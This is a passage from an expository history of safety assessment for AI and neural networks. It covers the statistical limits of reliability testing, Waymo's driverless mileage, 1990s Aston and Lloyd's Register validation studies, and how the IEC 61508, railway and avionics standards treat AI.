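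But Butler and Finelli calculated that if failures were not independent, the same three versions could have a failure probability anywhere from zero to about one in 100 per hour. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level.

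Littlewood and Strigini explained that this can happen even when the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others for every team. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the rest. Each version then fails once in 10,000 inputs. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in 100 million inputs, but they actually do so once in 100,000, a thousand times as often. Three networks trained on the same pump records would have a similar weakness, since the records include no pump in a frost.

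Testers could try to measure how often the versions fail together instead of assuming it. But if the whole system must fail less than once in a billion hours, joint failures must be at least that rare, and measuring their rate takes as long as testing the whole system. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the versions fail together once in ten million. Testers could run them for a century and would probably see no joint failures. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

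### When the program keeps changing

All these calculations assume that the test inputs match the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Suppose the pump network fails on every reading taken in frost, and frost accounts for 1% of real readings but only 0.01% of the test data. The network has a 97% chance of passing 300 tests, although its real failure rate is the 1% that the tests were supposed to exclude.

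The tests also have to be independent. If testers make 300 cases by slightly altering each of 30 recordings ten times, they may have the equivalent of only 30 independent tests, which is too few to show that the failure rate is below about 10%. Someone also has to notice every failure, which is difficult when an expert system has no written requirements.

The remaining assumption is that the program stays the same. IEC 61508 lets engineers combine experience from several sites only if all of them ran the identical version. A network that keeps learning breaks this condition every time its weights change. Suppose 1,000 machines share one network and update it every night. Each version gets 24,000 hours of use, so a day without failures shows only that that version's failure rate is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Ten years without failures would not lower this limit for any one version. If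 each machine learns separately, each version gets only 24 hours of use, and the limit is one failure in eight hours.

An assessor needs evidence that even a small update is unlikely to do much damage. Littlewood and Strigini discussed the same problem with repairs to ordinary programs. There is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time. Butler and Finelli remarked in a footnote that if the failure probability changes during a mission, testers must measure it separately for each moment. They saw no hope of doing this when testers could not measure even a constant probability.

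Developers can avoid the problem by fixing the weights before testing starts. A test run without failures then bounds the network's failure rate as it would for any other program. Ladkin (2018), in *AI and safety*, made much the same distinction after NASA had flown neural networks in flight controls. He answered "maybe" for networks trained in advance, provided that engineers could manage the stability proofs. For networks that keep training, he answered "no", because nobody could show the 10⁻⁹ failure rate that regulators expect.

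### Targets that testing can reach

Butler and Finelli considered accepting a less demanding reliability requirement or no longer trying to measure reliability by experiment, and liked neither option. Aviation regulators had in effect chosen the second by judging software on how its developers worked. Littlewood and Strigini objected that a very low failure probability was still required, and that regulators were accepting evidence too weak to show it. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety* (1996), Strigini and Fenton still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before the software was in operation.

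Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the whole system so that no single program has to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to have a separate safety mechanism. Showing with 99% confidence that a program meets the one-in-10,000 target takes about 46,000 failure-free tests, or 32 days at one simulated emergency a minute.

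Some tasks have modest reliability targets because people do them badly. Littlewood and Strigini mentioned robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable machine might reduce the risk to patients. For such tasks, the limits of statistical testing are no reason to reject a neural network with fixed weights, as long as the developers know the operational profile and can recognise a failure.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

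Driverless taxis have since accumulated far more operating experience than any safety-critical program using AI had in 1993. Waymo, an American operator, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Assuming an average speed of 20 miles per hour, which is reasonable for driving mostly on city streets, that is 13.6 million hours, or about 1,550 years.

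If no failure of a particular kind had occurred in that time, its rate would be below 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour with 95% confidence, which is within the range for SIL 2. Average speeds of 15 or 30 miles per hour would give 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ or 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, also within that range. To show a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour at 20 miles per hour, the cars would need to drive about 60 billion miles without such a failure, about 220 times as far as they have driven.

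Waymo's figures imply about 180 crashes in which somebody was injured and three with a serious injury or a death, regardless of who was at fault. Three serious crashes in 13.6 million hours give an upper limit of about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ such crashes per hour.

That is hundreds of times the aviation limit, but human drivers do much worse. Waymo estimates that average drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 such serious crashes. It estimates that people have 3.77 injury crashes of any severity per million miles, and its own cars 0.67. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only those that people would typically report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) puts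 the distance in that study at roughly 50 million miles. Because people crash so often, that distance was enough to show a clear improvement.

The record is weaker evidence about any one program because Waymo combines the miles from many software releases. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of cars in May 2026 because they might drive onto flooded roads, and nearly 3,900 in June because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways. Both recalls were for software faults, so the program changed while the miles were accumulating. Waymo defends combining releases as normal practice for measuring the overall effect of a technology, and it assesses each new release separately before use. The operational profile also has gaps. The cities in the data have no appreciable snowfall, so the miles provide little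 evidence about driving in snow.

Even 271.3 million miles is a short distance for measuring the rate of fatal crashes. Driving that far without one would show only that the rate is below 1.1 per 100 million miles. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison with human drivers.

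## 1994 to 1997: neural networks come up for assessment

Testing alone could not justify using a neural network in a demanding role, so in the mid-1990s several British researchers looked for other evidence that an assessor could use. Many people at the time thought networks did not belong in safety-critical systems at all. Christopher Bishop of Aston University, in *Neural Networks* (1995), attributed this view partly to how people presented the subject. Introductory texts compared networks with the brain, which gives a developer no idea how to check one. Bishop had also searched more than 800 pages of manuals for a major commercial package and found nothing about generalisation, which is how well a network performs on data not used in its training.

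A network can handle every known case and still generalise badly. In *Re: Correctness of NNs*, a message to an internet discussion group, William Armstrong (1992) gave the extreme example of a table that stores the right answers to the test cases. It will pass every test but is useless for anything else. New inputs would reveal this failure, so developers keep some of their data out of training and use it only for testing. Storing every answer is impossible, since even at 32 by 32 pixels there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible black-and-white images.

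### Specifying a function that nobody knows

Morgan and Austin (1995), in *Safety critical neural networks*, complained that neural networks had no "rigid" specification methods, meaning methods that leave no room for misinterpretation. If such a method existed, proving that a network met its specification might seem easier than proving that a program did, because networks are simple compared with most software and statisticians already had suitable methods. A network of the common type carries out the same fairly short series of arithmetic steps whatever the input, whereas an ordinary program may take a different path each time.

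But Morgan and Austin also saw why this might not work. Engineers manage a complex conventional design by dividing it into parts, but nobody knew how to divide a trained network into useful parts. Developers also tended to choose networks for problems they could not define precisely, so existing verification methods were unlikely to succeed. Morgan and Austin thought more complete testing might have to replace those methods. In 1996 they and a colleague, Bedford, published requirements for a standard under which assessors could certify networks for safety-critical use.

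An assessor can still ask for a partial specification. *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (Paven, 1996), a master's thesis at Aston, lists what it should contain. Developers can state the purpose in ordinary language with an error rate, such as recognising handwritten characters with at most 1% wrong. They can give the range of each input and identify any values that might make the equipment unsafe. They can also require more accuracy where mistakes are more dangerous, for example an error of at most 1% above 100°C and 5% elsewhere. This is close to Rushby's idea of minimum competency for expert systems.

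Paven wanted testable limits on failure rates too, and suggested "at most one major mode failure per 100 million hours of operation". By the 1993 arithmetic, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 34,000 years of failure-free running. It was also hard to work out how accurate a network had to be. Engineers had to translate each way the equipment could fail into a limit on the network's error, often working back through several other functions that processed the network's output before it reached the equipment.

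### What can go wrong in training

A network's training data rarely covers every possible combination of inputs. If developers divide the range of each input into ten parts, one input gives ten boxes, two inputs give 100, and ten inputs give ten billion. Paven reported that real systems commonly had about ten inputs, while developers generally had fewer than 10,000 examples, so at most one box in a million would contain an example. Many of the empty boxes represent combinations that can't physically occur, but someone has to identify them.

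Cleaning the data can remove cases an assessor would want to see. Some sensors return no reading when the quantity they measure goes too high, so a developer who deletes incomplete records may delete the most extreme conditions. Developers also discard outliers, because a single wild reading can distort training. But a rare equipment failure looks like an outlier, and discarding it leaves the network with no example of an event it may be meant to detect.

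Paven also warned about problems with more than one right answer. Standard training makes a network predict the average of the answers in similar examples. If half the drivers in a set of recordings steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, a network trained on the recordings might steer straight into it.

The training program can settle on poor weights even if the data is good. It measures the total error over all the examples and keeps adjusting the weights to reduce it until no small adjustment helps. It may then have found only a local minimum, meaning that a very different set of weights would do much better. Developers therefore run the training many times from different random starting weights and compare the results. To repeat the work, an assessor needs those starting weights as well as the data.

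Reducing the error as far as possible can also be a mistake. Suppose the flow through a pump equals its speed, in suitable units. An engineer with an imprecise meter records flows of 0, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.2 at speeds of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The best straight line misses these readings by up to 0.26, while a cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers, passes through all of them. At a speed of 0.5, where the true flow is 0.5, the line gives 0.53 and the curve gives 0.76. The curve has reproduced the meter's errors along with the pump's behaviour, which engineers call overfitting. A network can do the same if it has too many weights or if developers train it for too long. The usual sign is that the error on the training examples keeps falling while the error on separate test data starts to rise.

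The same curve is far worse outside the range of the data. At a speed of 5, the line gives 5.1, which is nearly right, and the curve gives 14. Using a model beyond its data is called extrapolation. It is easy to see where the data ends when there is only one input, but with ten it is hard even to say which points lie between the others, and a large gap in the middle may be as dangerous as the outer edge. Paven therefore treated a network as extrapolating wherever there are few training examples nearby.

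Finally, a fixed network can become less accurate as the system it models changes, which engineers call drift. An engine, for example, responds differently to the same controls as it wears. Retraining the network in service might correct the drift, but Paven left out such adaptive systems because they raised assessment problems that nobody had solved.

### Novelty detection and error bars

Bishop wanted developers to treat neural networks as a branch of statistics. If they train a network in the right way, they can read its outputs as probabilities and make the decision in a separate step. He used medical screening as an example. Tumours are rare, so developers may include extra tumour images in the training data to give the network enough to learn from. Suppose half the training images show tumours, but only 1% of the images in real screening do. If the network gives a new image a 90% probability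 of showing a tumour, the developers have to adjust both possibilities for the difference:

tumour: 0.9 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.018

normal: 0.1 × 0.99/0.5 = 0.198

The corrected probability of a tumour is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.198), or about 8%. If missing a tumour is 100 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test, 8% is easily high enough to order the test. A doctor or an assessor can see the figure of 100 and dispute it, and the hospital can change it without retraining the network. The hospital can also set a threshold, such as 95%, and send an image to a human expert whenever neither answer's probability reaches it.

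These probabilities are useful only for inputs that resemble the training data. A network trained on chest X-rays will still produce a probability, possibly a high one, for an X-ray of a foot. Bishop had addressed this problem in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) with a numerical measure of how much an input differs from the training data. He demonstrated it on a system that monitors oil flow in pipelines.

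One way to measure novelty is to draw a small bell curve around each training example and add the curves together. The more examples there are near a point, the higher the total. If the total at a new input is below a chosen threshold, the system warns that the network's answer may be unreliable. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, built up a similar model of normal medical signals and used it to pick out epileptic seizures in a recording.

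An error bar gives more information than a warning, because it shows how far a prediction is likely to be out. Williams, Qazaz and colleagues (1995), in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, split the uncertainty into two parts. One is noise in the measurements, and the other is uncertainty about the weights, which shrinks as examples accumulate. The calculation is easiest for a simple model that divides the input range into boxes and predicts one value for each box. Suppose such a model predicts the flow through a pump in litres per minute. The meter readings scatter with a standard deviation of 2, so their variance (the standard deviation squared) is 4. Before collecting any data, the engineers can predict the flow only to within a standard deviation of 20, a variance of 400. With *n* examples in a box, the variance of a prediction there is

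4 + 1/(1/400 + *n*/4).

The error bars below are two standard deviations on either side. If the assumptions are right, about 95% of readings will fall within them.

| Examples in the box | Variance due to noise | Variance due to the weights | Error bar (litres per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 400 | ±40 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.96 | ±5.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | ±4.5 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.04 | ±4.0 |

A single example cuts the error bar from ±40 to ±5.6. Williams and colleagues warned that this may be far too optimistic, because the model assumes that the noise is the same everywhere and estimates it mainly from the boxes with plenty of data. If the pump's readings really vary by ±40 in frost, one frosty reading is not enough to show this, and the model would still give an error bar of ±5.6. So the error bars may be least trustworthy where data is scarce, which is where a safety engineer most needs them.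 Williams and colleagues were already working on models in which the noise could vary.

Error bars also apply to one input at a time and do not limit the error over the whole range. Paven considered a branch of learning theory that does. For a network that sorts inputs into two classes, the theory gives a number of training examples that is enough, with high probability, to keep the error rate below a chosen level. This number is usually too large to be practical because the theory allows for the worst case. The theory also assumes that future inputs will come from the same source as the training data, so it does not protect against drift or an unrepresentative sample.

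### Combining several networks

Other researchers returned to the idea of running several versions of a program and taking a vote on their outputs. Knight and Leveson had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and writing extra versions by hand is expensive. Training extra networks takes computer time but very little programmer time. In *Engineering Multiversion Neural-Net Systems* (1996), Partridge and Yates proposed training many more networks than they needed and then choosing a set whose failures overlapped as little as possible.

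Partridge and Yates (1997), in *Data-Defined Problems and Multiversion Neural-Net Systems*, tested groups of neural networks on 20,000 distorted images of printed letters, each reduced to 16 measurements. They trained more than 130 networks on 16,000 of the letters, picked three sets of nine, using a different measure of diversity for each set, and tested them on the remaining 4,000 letters. Under a simple majority vote, the three sets were right on 82% to 86% of the letters, but the best single network in each set scored 89%. The sets included some very poor networks for the sake of diversity, the worst of which recognised only about a third of the letters.

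Adding up the networks' scores for each letter and choosing the highest total worked much better, with about 93% correct. Suppose two networks narrowly prefer Q to O and a third strongly prefers O. A vote gives Q, but the total may give O because it reflects how close each decision was. When Partridge and Yates also gave more weight to the better networks, the best set reached 94.6%, a large improvement that still left about one letter in 19 wrong.

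Diversity helps only if the networks fail on different inputs. *Combining diverse neural nets* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 1997) defined four levels of diversity. At the highest level, no two networks fail on the same input, so the majority is always right. At the lowest, some inputs make every network fail, so no way of combining them can be fully reliable. Researchers can only estimate the level from the test data they have, so if they test without frosty readings, they can't discover that all the networks fail in frost.

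### Lloyd's Register looks for a method

Lloyd's Register had certified ships since 1760 and had moved into software. Paven explained that neural networks were a potential new market and that the first company able to assess them would have an advantage over its competitors. But Lloyd's Register might be liable if a network it had certified failed in the conditions covered by the certificate. Its usual methods no longer covered every aspect of safety, so it asked Aston University to develop new ones. The Neural Computing Research Group's *Validation and Verification of Neural Network Systems*, a page about Aston's three-year project, also lists AEA Technology, British Aerospace and a government research council as backers.

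*Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* (Nabney, Paven and colleagues, 1997) reported the first results. The team wanted guidelines that a trained software assessor could use, and limited the work to two common kinds of network, multi-layer perceptrons and radial basis function networks. A multi-layer perceptron consists of layers of units like the pump unit described earlier. In a radial basis function network, each unit typically responds only to inputs close to a particular point. The study covered networks that sort inputs into classes or predict a number, which the team estimated made up 70% to 80% of applications in process modelling, monitoring and control. It did not cover special hardware or networks that control equipment directly.

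Nabney and colleagues divided development into six stages. Developers first define the problem and decide how to measure success. They collect data and anything else known about the system, then check the data for gaps and errors. They train a range of models, including simple ones for comparison. They then connect the chosen model to the rest of the software, and continue to check it in service, retraining it when necessary. At any stage they may have to return to an earlier one, for instance to collect more data. Collecting and preparing data can take up to 40% of the development time, according to the British Department of Trade and Industry's 1994 *Best Practice Guidelines for Neural Computing Applications*, which Nabney and colleagues cited.

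One argument from this period compared training a neural network to compiling a program. A compiler translates source code into machine code that a computer can run. In the comparison, the training software corresponds to the compiler and the finished weights to the machine code. Because the training software is an ordinary program, assessors can check it by existing methods. It is also smaller and simpler than most compilers, and developers can reuse it for many applications.

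The comparison fails because a source program defines what should happen for every input, whereas training data defines the right answer only for the examples it contains. Engineers can therefore judge whether a compiler has translated a program correctly, but correct training software can still turn good examples into a network that behaves dangerously on inputs between them. Rushby's similar comparison for expert systems had avoided this problem, because engineers could check the causal model behind the rules. Nabney and colleagues recognised that the data had become part of the program and wanted developers to control it as strictly as any other project document. But they admitted that few objective tests existed for whether data was good enough or represented the problem.

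In their guidelines, Nabney and colleagues asked assessors to check both how developers had built a network and whether it met its specification, since neither check was enough alone. Developers had to record the random numbers they used, so that others could repeat the experiments, and to test their assumptions about the data. For safety-critical uses, the system should also monitor the novelty of its inputs while running. The guidelines mostly did not require particular techniques. Nabney and colleagues defended this by pointing out that conventional control engineers also relied on approximate models and rules of thumb, and allowed wide margins for error.

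### The Questar sleep monitor

Nabney and colleagues tried the guidelines on two real projects, with software assessors from Lloyd's Register taking part. The first was Questar, which Oxford University had developed with Oxford Instruments to help diagnose sleep disorders. It used radial basis function networks to analyse the electrical activity of a patient's brain and score wakefulness every second on a scale from −1 to 1. People had previously done this by hand at 30-second intervals, which took about an hour for each night of sleep. Questar took ten seconds, and clinicians were already using it.

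Much of the work impressed the assessors. The developers had drawn on 30 years of clinical experience to choose what to measure, had searched systematically for the best network size, and could repeat all their experiments automatically. They had compared Questar with human scoring on 7,200 test samples and tested it under clinical conditions. Its results correlated with those of the human experts.

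If the developers had run 7,200 independent tests without a failure, they could have put the failure probability below about one in 2,400 with 95% confidence. But a correlation with human scoring does not measure how often a system fails, and the developers set performance targets only at the end of the project. They also had not asked clinicians how serious each kind of mistake would be, although Bishop's method needs that information to choose the best answer. There may also have been far fewer than 7,200 independent tests, because a single eight-hour night yields 28,800 one-second readings, all from one patient and usually one recorder. Nobody had examined how a different type of recorder would affect the results.

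The safety checks were also weak. The developers had calculated confidence measures such as error bars, but these did not generalise to new data. The assessors also learned of Questar's known tendency to classify unfamiliar signals as wakefulness. A strange signal from a loose sensor might therefore look to a clinician like a patient waking in the night, and Questar had no novelty detector to warn of this.

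A novelty detector might not have been hard to add. As Paven noted, all the units in a radial basis function network respond weakly to an input far from the training data, so a weak response can serve as a warning. Roberts and Tarassenko, who were among the researchers behind Questar's approach to sleep analysis, had already published their own method for medical signals. Questar was a diagnostic aid and left the decision to a clinician. But it saved time because nobody had to go through the whole night's recording by hand, which made a clinician less likely to notice a bad signal.

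### The engine management prototype

The second project was a prototype that Aston was developing with a maker of engine management systems. These systems use lookup tables to set the ignition timing and the amount of fuel injected. Engineers fill in the tables by running an engine at various speeds, loads and temperatures and adjusting it until they are satisfied. Each input typically has 16 bands, so a table with three inputs would have 4,096 entries, and engineers measure only some of them. The system estimates the rest by linear interpolation, which joins the measured points with straight lines. Aston hoped that a neural network would give smoother results.

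Interpolation is useful for safety because an estimate between two measured values can't be higher or lower than both. A network's output has no such limit unless its designers add one. Armstrong had proposed a similar limit in 1992, suggesting that developers could define a satisfactory output as one within a set amount of the output for a neighbouring input.

Nabney and colleagues found that the prototype followed the guidelines well for such an early project, and they praised its thorough work on error bars. But its developers had not fully specified how well it had to perform or ranked its objectives, even though a good engine setting is a compromise between performance, emissions, fuel economy and how the car feels to drive. The early findings were scattered through notebooks, and the assessors had trouble tracing parts of the design back to requirements.

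The developers had also assumed, without checking, that measurement errors followed a bell curve of the same width everywhere. They therefore trained the network by minimising the sum of the squared errors, which gives large errors great influence. Suppose four measurements of the best ignition timing are 9, 10, 10 and 11 degrees, and a faulty fifth is 30. The value with the smallest sum of squared errors is 14, which is higher than all four good readings. The developers' thorough work on error bars also depended partly on this untested assumption of constant noise, which Williams and colleagues had identified as a cause of misleading error bars where data is sparse, as it was in these tables.

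### Was it comparable to conventional software?

Nabney and colleagues concluded that if developers build a neural network methodically and test it properly, assessors should be able to verify and validate it about as effectively as conventional software. They blamed the problems in the two projects on how new the technology was. No standards existed for neural networks, many developers were academics with little experience of commercial software, and nobody could set exact targets before learning what a network could do. The lead engineers on both projects found the assessment useful and convincing.

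This explanation is reasonable for some of the faults. Writing up notebooks, setting targets after a feasibility study and asking clinicians about the consequences of mistakes require discipline but no new science. Nabney and colleagues pointed out that assessors found the same faults in conventional projects.

Other faults were harder to correct, because more experience with documentation would not solve them. Questar's developers were among the leading experts in Britain, yet the confidence measures they built failed on new data. The guidelines had no good test for whether data was representative, which for a neural network is much like having no good way to review the requirements.

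The study also gave little direct evidence for comparing neural networks with conventional software. Nabney and colleagues did not assess any conventional programs by the same method, and Aston was helping to assess its own prototype. The study covered only two projects, and neither network controlled anything dangerous in service. Conventional software was not a very high standard of comparison either, since safety engineers disagreed about how much anyone could show about its reliability.

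The conclusion is most convincing for a network with fixed weights in an advisory or other modest role, and much less so for the highest integrity levels, which Nabney and colleagues left for later work. They admitted that some of their checks still depended on rules of thumb and that this was undesirable where integrity requirements were strictest. Even so, they thought networks should fit well into safety cases, because networks make probabilistic predictions and safety cases normally set limits on the probability of failure.

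A neural network may give one answer a probability of 99.99%, but a safety case requires an estimate of how often the whole system will fail dangerously in use. The developers first have to show that answers with this rating are wrong no more than once in 10,000 times, which takes about 30,000 realistic, independent tests without a failure. For an engine controller that runs continuously, even the least demanding end of SIL 1 requires about 300,000 failure-free hours.

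Fischer (1997) examined safety cases in another Aston thesis supported by Lloyd's Register. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing safety criteria for artificial neural networks* (2003), found that networks in safety-critical applications were still typically limited to giving advice.

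## 1997 to 2001: what the safety standards said about AI

The Aston researchers had complained that no standards existed for neural networks. Assessors in the late 1990s therefore had to use general software standards, most of which had no separate entry for AI. The best-known exception is IEC 61508, which has one table row on AI. Engineers later read that row as a near-ban on AI in all but the least demanding safety functions.

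### One row in a table

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, has tables of techniques for the different stages of development, with a grade for each technique at each SIL. A draft from December 1997, a year before publication, explains the grades. HR means highly recommended, R means recommended less strongly, a dash means no recommendation for or against, and NR means "positively not recommended".

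AI is item 5 in the table on software architecture, where its full name is "Artificial intelligence - fault correction". These are its grades in the draft, with those of some other techniques from the same table:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detection and diagnosis | – | R | HR | HR |
| Safety bag | – | R | R | R |
| Forward recovery | R | R | R | R |
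| Graceful degradation | R | R | HR | HR |
| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | – | NR | NR | NR |

All six deal with things that go wrong while a system is running. In forward recovery, for instance, a program that detects a fault changes its state to one that will soon be consistent again. Graceful degradation drops less important functions to keep the vital ones going. Dynamic reconfiguration moves the software onto whatever hardware still works.

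A developer may still use a technique graded NR, but one who wants to use AI for fault correction at SIL 2 should explain why during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement. The same applies to a developer who leaves out an HR technique, unless the table lists an alternative and the developer uses it. Fault detection and diagnosis is HR at SIL 3 and 4 and has no listed alternative, so a team that omits it at those levels needs the same kind of agreement as a team that uses AI. Developers can't ignore the grades, because the tables are an integral part of the edition published in December 1998.

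The grades for programming languages help explain how NR works. In the Bureau of Indian Standards' reprint of part 7, which describes the techniques, plain C is NR at SIL 3 and 4. The next row covers C with a restricted subset, a coding standard and static analysis tools (which check a program without running it), and this combination is HR at every level. Developers using C could therefore see what to add. AI had no equivalent row, so its developers had to work out the conditions themselves and persuade an assessor to accept them.

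### What the committee meant by fault correction

Part 7 describes the technique in about half a page. The stated aim is to react to possible hazards "in a very flexible way" by combining several methods and models of the process with some analysis of safety and reliability while the system runs. According to the description, AI can support fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervision very efficiently "in diverse channels of a system", meaning separate parts that work on the same task but are designed differently.

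The description also explains this optimism. People who write specifications often have a design in mind already, and its faults can get into the specification. Developers who derive the AI's rules directly from the specification can check the rules against it and may avoid some of these faults. Rushby had recommended something similar when he praised the satellite rules that developers generated from a model.

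A note after this praise refers the reader to the negative recommendation in part 3. The clause cites two works, a 1986 paper on automatic programming and a 1989 textbook on expert systems. Nothing in the clause concerns learning from data.

The same note points to a warning about correcting faulty data, which explains much of the committee's caution. Suppose a transmitter sends each bit three times, so that 1 becomes 111. If interference flips one bit and the receiver gets 101, a majority vote restores the 1. If it flips two and the receiver gets 001, the vote produces a 0, and the receiver treats this wrong value as repaired. Because such a code can correct only a fixed share of errors, safety-related systems should normally discard faulty data, according to part 7. Engineers can calculate that share for a code, but nobody knew how to calculate it for an AI program that reasons its way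 to a correction.

In the boiler example, a conventional system whose water gauge fails would discard the reading, shut off the burner and show the operators a fault message. An AI fault-correction system might instead estimate the water level from the flow through the feed pump and the amount of steam, and keep the boiler running. If there is a leak that the estimate doesn't allow for, the boiler runs dry while the operators see a plausible water level on their screens.

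### How the row became a near-ban

When engineers later wrote about the entry, they broadened it, in part by dropping the words "fault correction". Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker, paraphrases the entry as advice against AI at any level above SIL 1. In a paper on railways, Milburn and Erskine (2019) likewise wrote that IEC 61508 positively does not recommend AI above SIL 1. They had in mind AI that might drive trains, control signals or schedule maintenance.

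The other step was to treat "not recommended" as "not allowed". Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, wrote that IEC 61508 "practically forbid[s]" AI in many critical infrastructures. They blamed the standard for holding back energy-saving technology for decades.

This is understandable, because an engineer who searches the tables for guidance on AI finds only that row. Also, by the time these papers were written, most people used the term to mean neural networks, which could do far more than correct faults.

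The text supports the narrow interpretation much better. The table lists techniques that developers can add to make software safer, not every task that software might perform. The strongest evidence is the entry for the safety bag. The committee recommended safety bags at SIL 2, 3 and 4, and the only work that part 7 cites for the technique is a conference paper called *Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety*. The committee would hardly have sent readers to that paper if it had meant to discourage all AI at those levels. ELEKTRA's safety rules had also been in use at Austrian stations since 1989, and they blocked dangerous commands without trying to correct anything.

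It was reasonable for the committee to single out fault correction, because running the plant can be the safer job for AI. If an AI controller makes a mistake, an independent protection system can still shut the plant down. AI that corrects faults may take the place of that shutdown, as in the boiler with the broken gauge. Supporters of the broad reading could reply that AI too unpredictable to correct a fault must also be too unpredictable to run the plant, but that overlooks the protection system.

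The 2010 edition gave the broad reading some support. Sovrano and Masetti list the properties that AI may impair according to that edition, including simplicity, predictable behaviour and a design that people can verify and test. Most kinds of AI make these properties hard to achieve, whatever they are used for. The broad reading also fairly describes what an assessor would have accepted around 2000, though mainly for reasons other than the row about AI.

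### Checking the numbers

The requirements that apply to all software were a bigger obstacle. Under the draft of part 3, verifiers had to consider whether the development and verification teams could read each module's design, and whether people could test it and change it safely. They also had to check data, including the "correctness of the data values" that an application used.

The committee's example was a machine tool that reads a "parts program", a file of instructions for making a part. The same software interprets the file for every part, and according to a note, the file itself would count as a program in other contexts. A neural network has the same structure, with a short program that reads a long list of weights. A verifier can check each measurement in a parts program against the engineering drawing, but has no comparable reference for checking that a pump's vibration should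 have a weight of 1.5.

This requirement also applies at SIL 1, where the row about AI does not advise against its use. So for a neural network in a modest role, the obstacle was a clause about data that does not mention AI. Part 3 also covers software used to develop a safety-related system, which would include the training software, but assessors could treat that as an ordinary program.

### Railways: a similar row

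ISO 26262, a later standard for cars, had no entry on AI when Sovrano and Masetti wrote, and they took this to mean that it allowed AI. The Analog Devices engineer also found no mention of AI in it but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought that car makers would, in theory, have to fall back on IEC 61508 and its row about AI.

The railway standard, EN 50128, had no such gap. The edition published by CENELEC (2001), the European committee for electrical standards, has a clause on software architecture and a binding annex of technique tables. One row covers AI fault correction, which is graded NR at the higher levels. AdaCore's *CENELEC EN 50128* explains that developers who use an NR technique need to give their reasons, as under IEC 61508. The railway grades also include M, for techniques that developers must use, but no grade for techniques that they must never use, so developers can still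 argue for using an NR technique.

In CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), which replaced EN 50128, the row covers "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", so the railway standard's wording now matches the broad reading.

### Aircraft: tracing and covering the code

DO-178B does not mention AI and does not ban it at high integrity levels, though Sovrano and Masetti include the aviation guidelines among standards that do. The standard is difficult for AI to meet because of two general requirements, traceability and structural coverage.

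Traceability means that developers can link every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. This helps them find unimplemented requirements and code that no requirement calls for. The developer of an expert system might link each rule to a statement by an expert. The developer of a neural network can easily trace its code to a requirement such as "calculate the weighted sum", but can't trace the individual weights to anything.

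Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. For the instruction "if the pressure is high and the valve is shut, sound the alarm", level C requires every statement to run at least once, so one test with high pressure and a shut valve is enough. Level B also requires every decision to go both ways, which takes a second test in which the alarm stays silent. At level A, testers must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests in total, one with high pressure and a shut valve, one with low pressure and a shut valve, and one with high pressure and an open valve.

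Engineers write tests from the requirements, then look for code the tests did not reach. Unreached code may mean that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code is left over from an earlier version. This method works because an ordinary program handles different situations in different pieces of code.

The pump unit described earlier handles every situation in the same piece of code. Its program needs only three steps:

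1. Set *s* to −2.
2. Multiply each reading by its weight and add the result to *s*.
3. If *s* is above zero, give a warning.

Two tests cover this program completely. In the first, temperature and vibration are both 1 and the unit should give a warning. In the second, vibration drops to 0.5 and the unit should give no warning. Together, the tests run every statement in the program and take its only decision both ways. Because that decision has a single condition, they even satisfy the rule for level A.

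Now suppose somebody swaps the two weights by mistake. The program is unchanged, so the coverage is still 100%, and both tests still pass:

| Weights for temperature and vibration | Test 1: readings of 1 and 1 | Test 2: readings of 1 and 0.5 | In service: readings of 0.7 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 1.5 (correct) | *s* = 0.3, warning | *s* = −0.45, silent | *s* = 0.06, warning |
| 1.5 and 0.8 (swapped) | *s* = 0.3, warning | *s* = −0.1, silent | *s* = −0.15, silent |

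The last column shows a fairly warm pump vibrating as hard as the scale allows. The correct unit gives a warning, but the swapped one does not. A unit with weights of −1 for temperature and 3.5 for vibration also passes both tests, even though heat makes it less likely to give a warning. At a vibration of 0.85, it warns about a cold pump but not a hot one.

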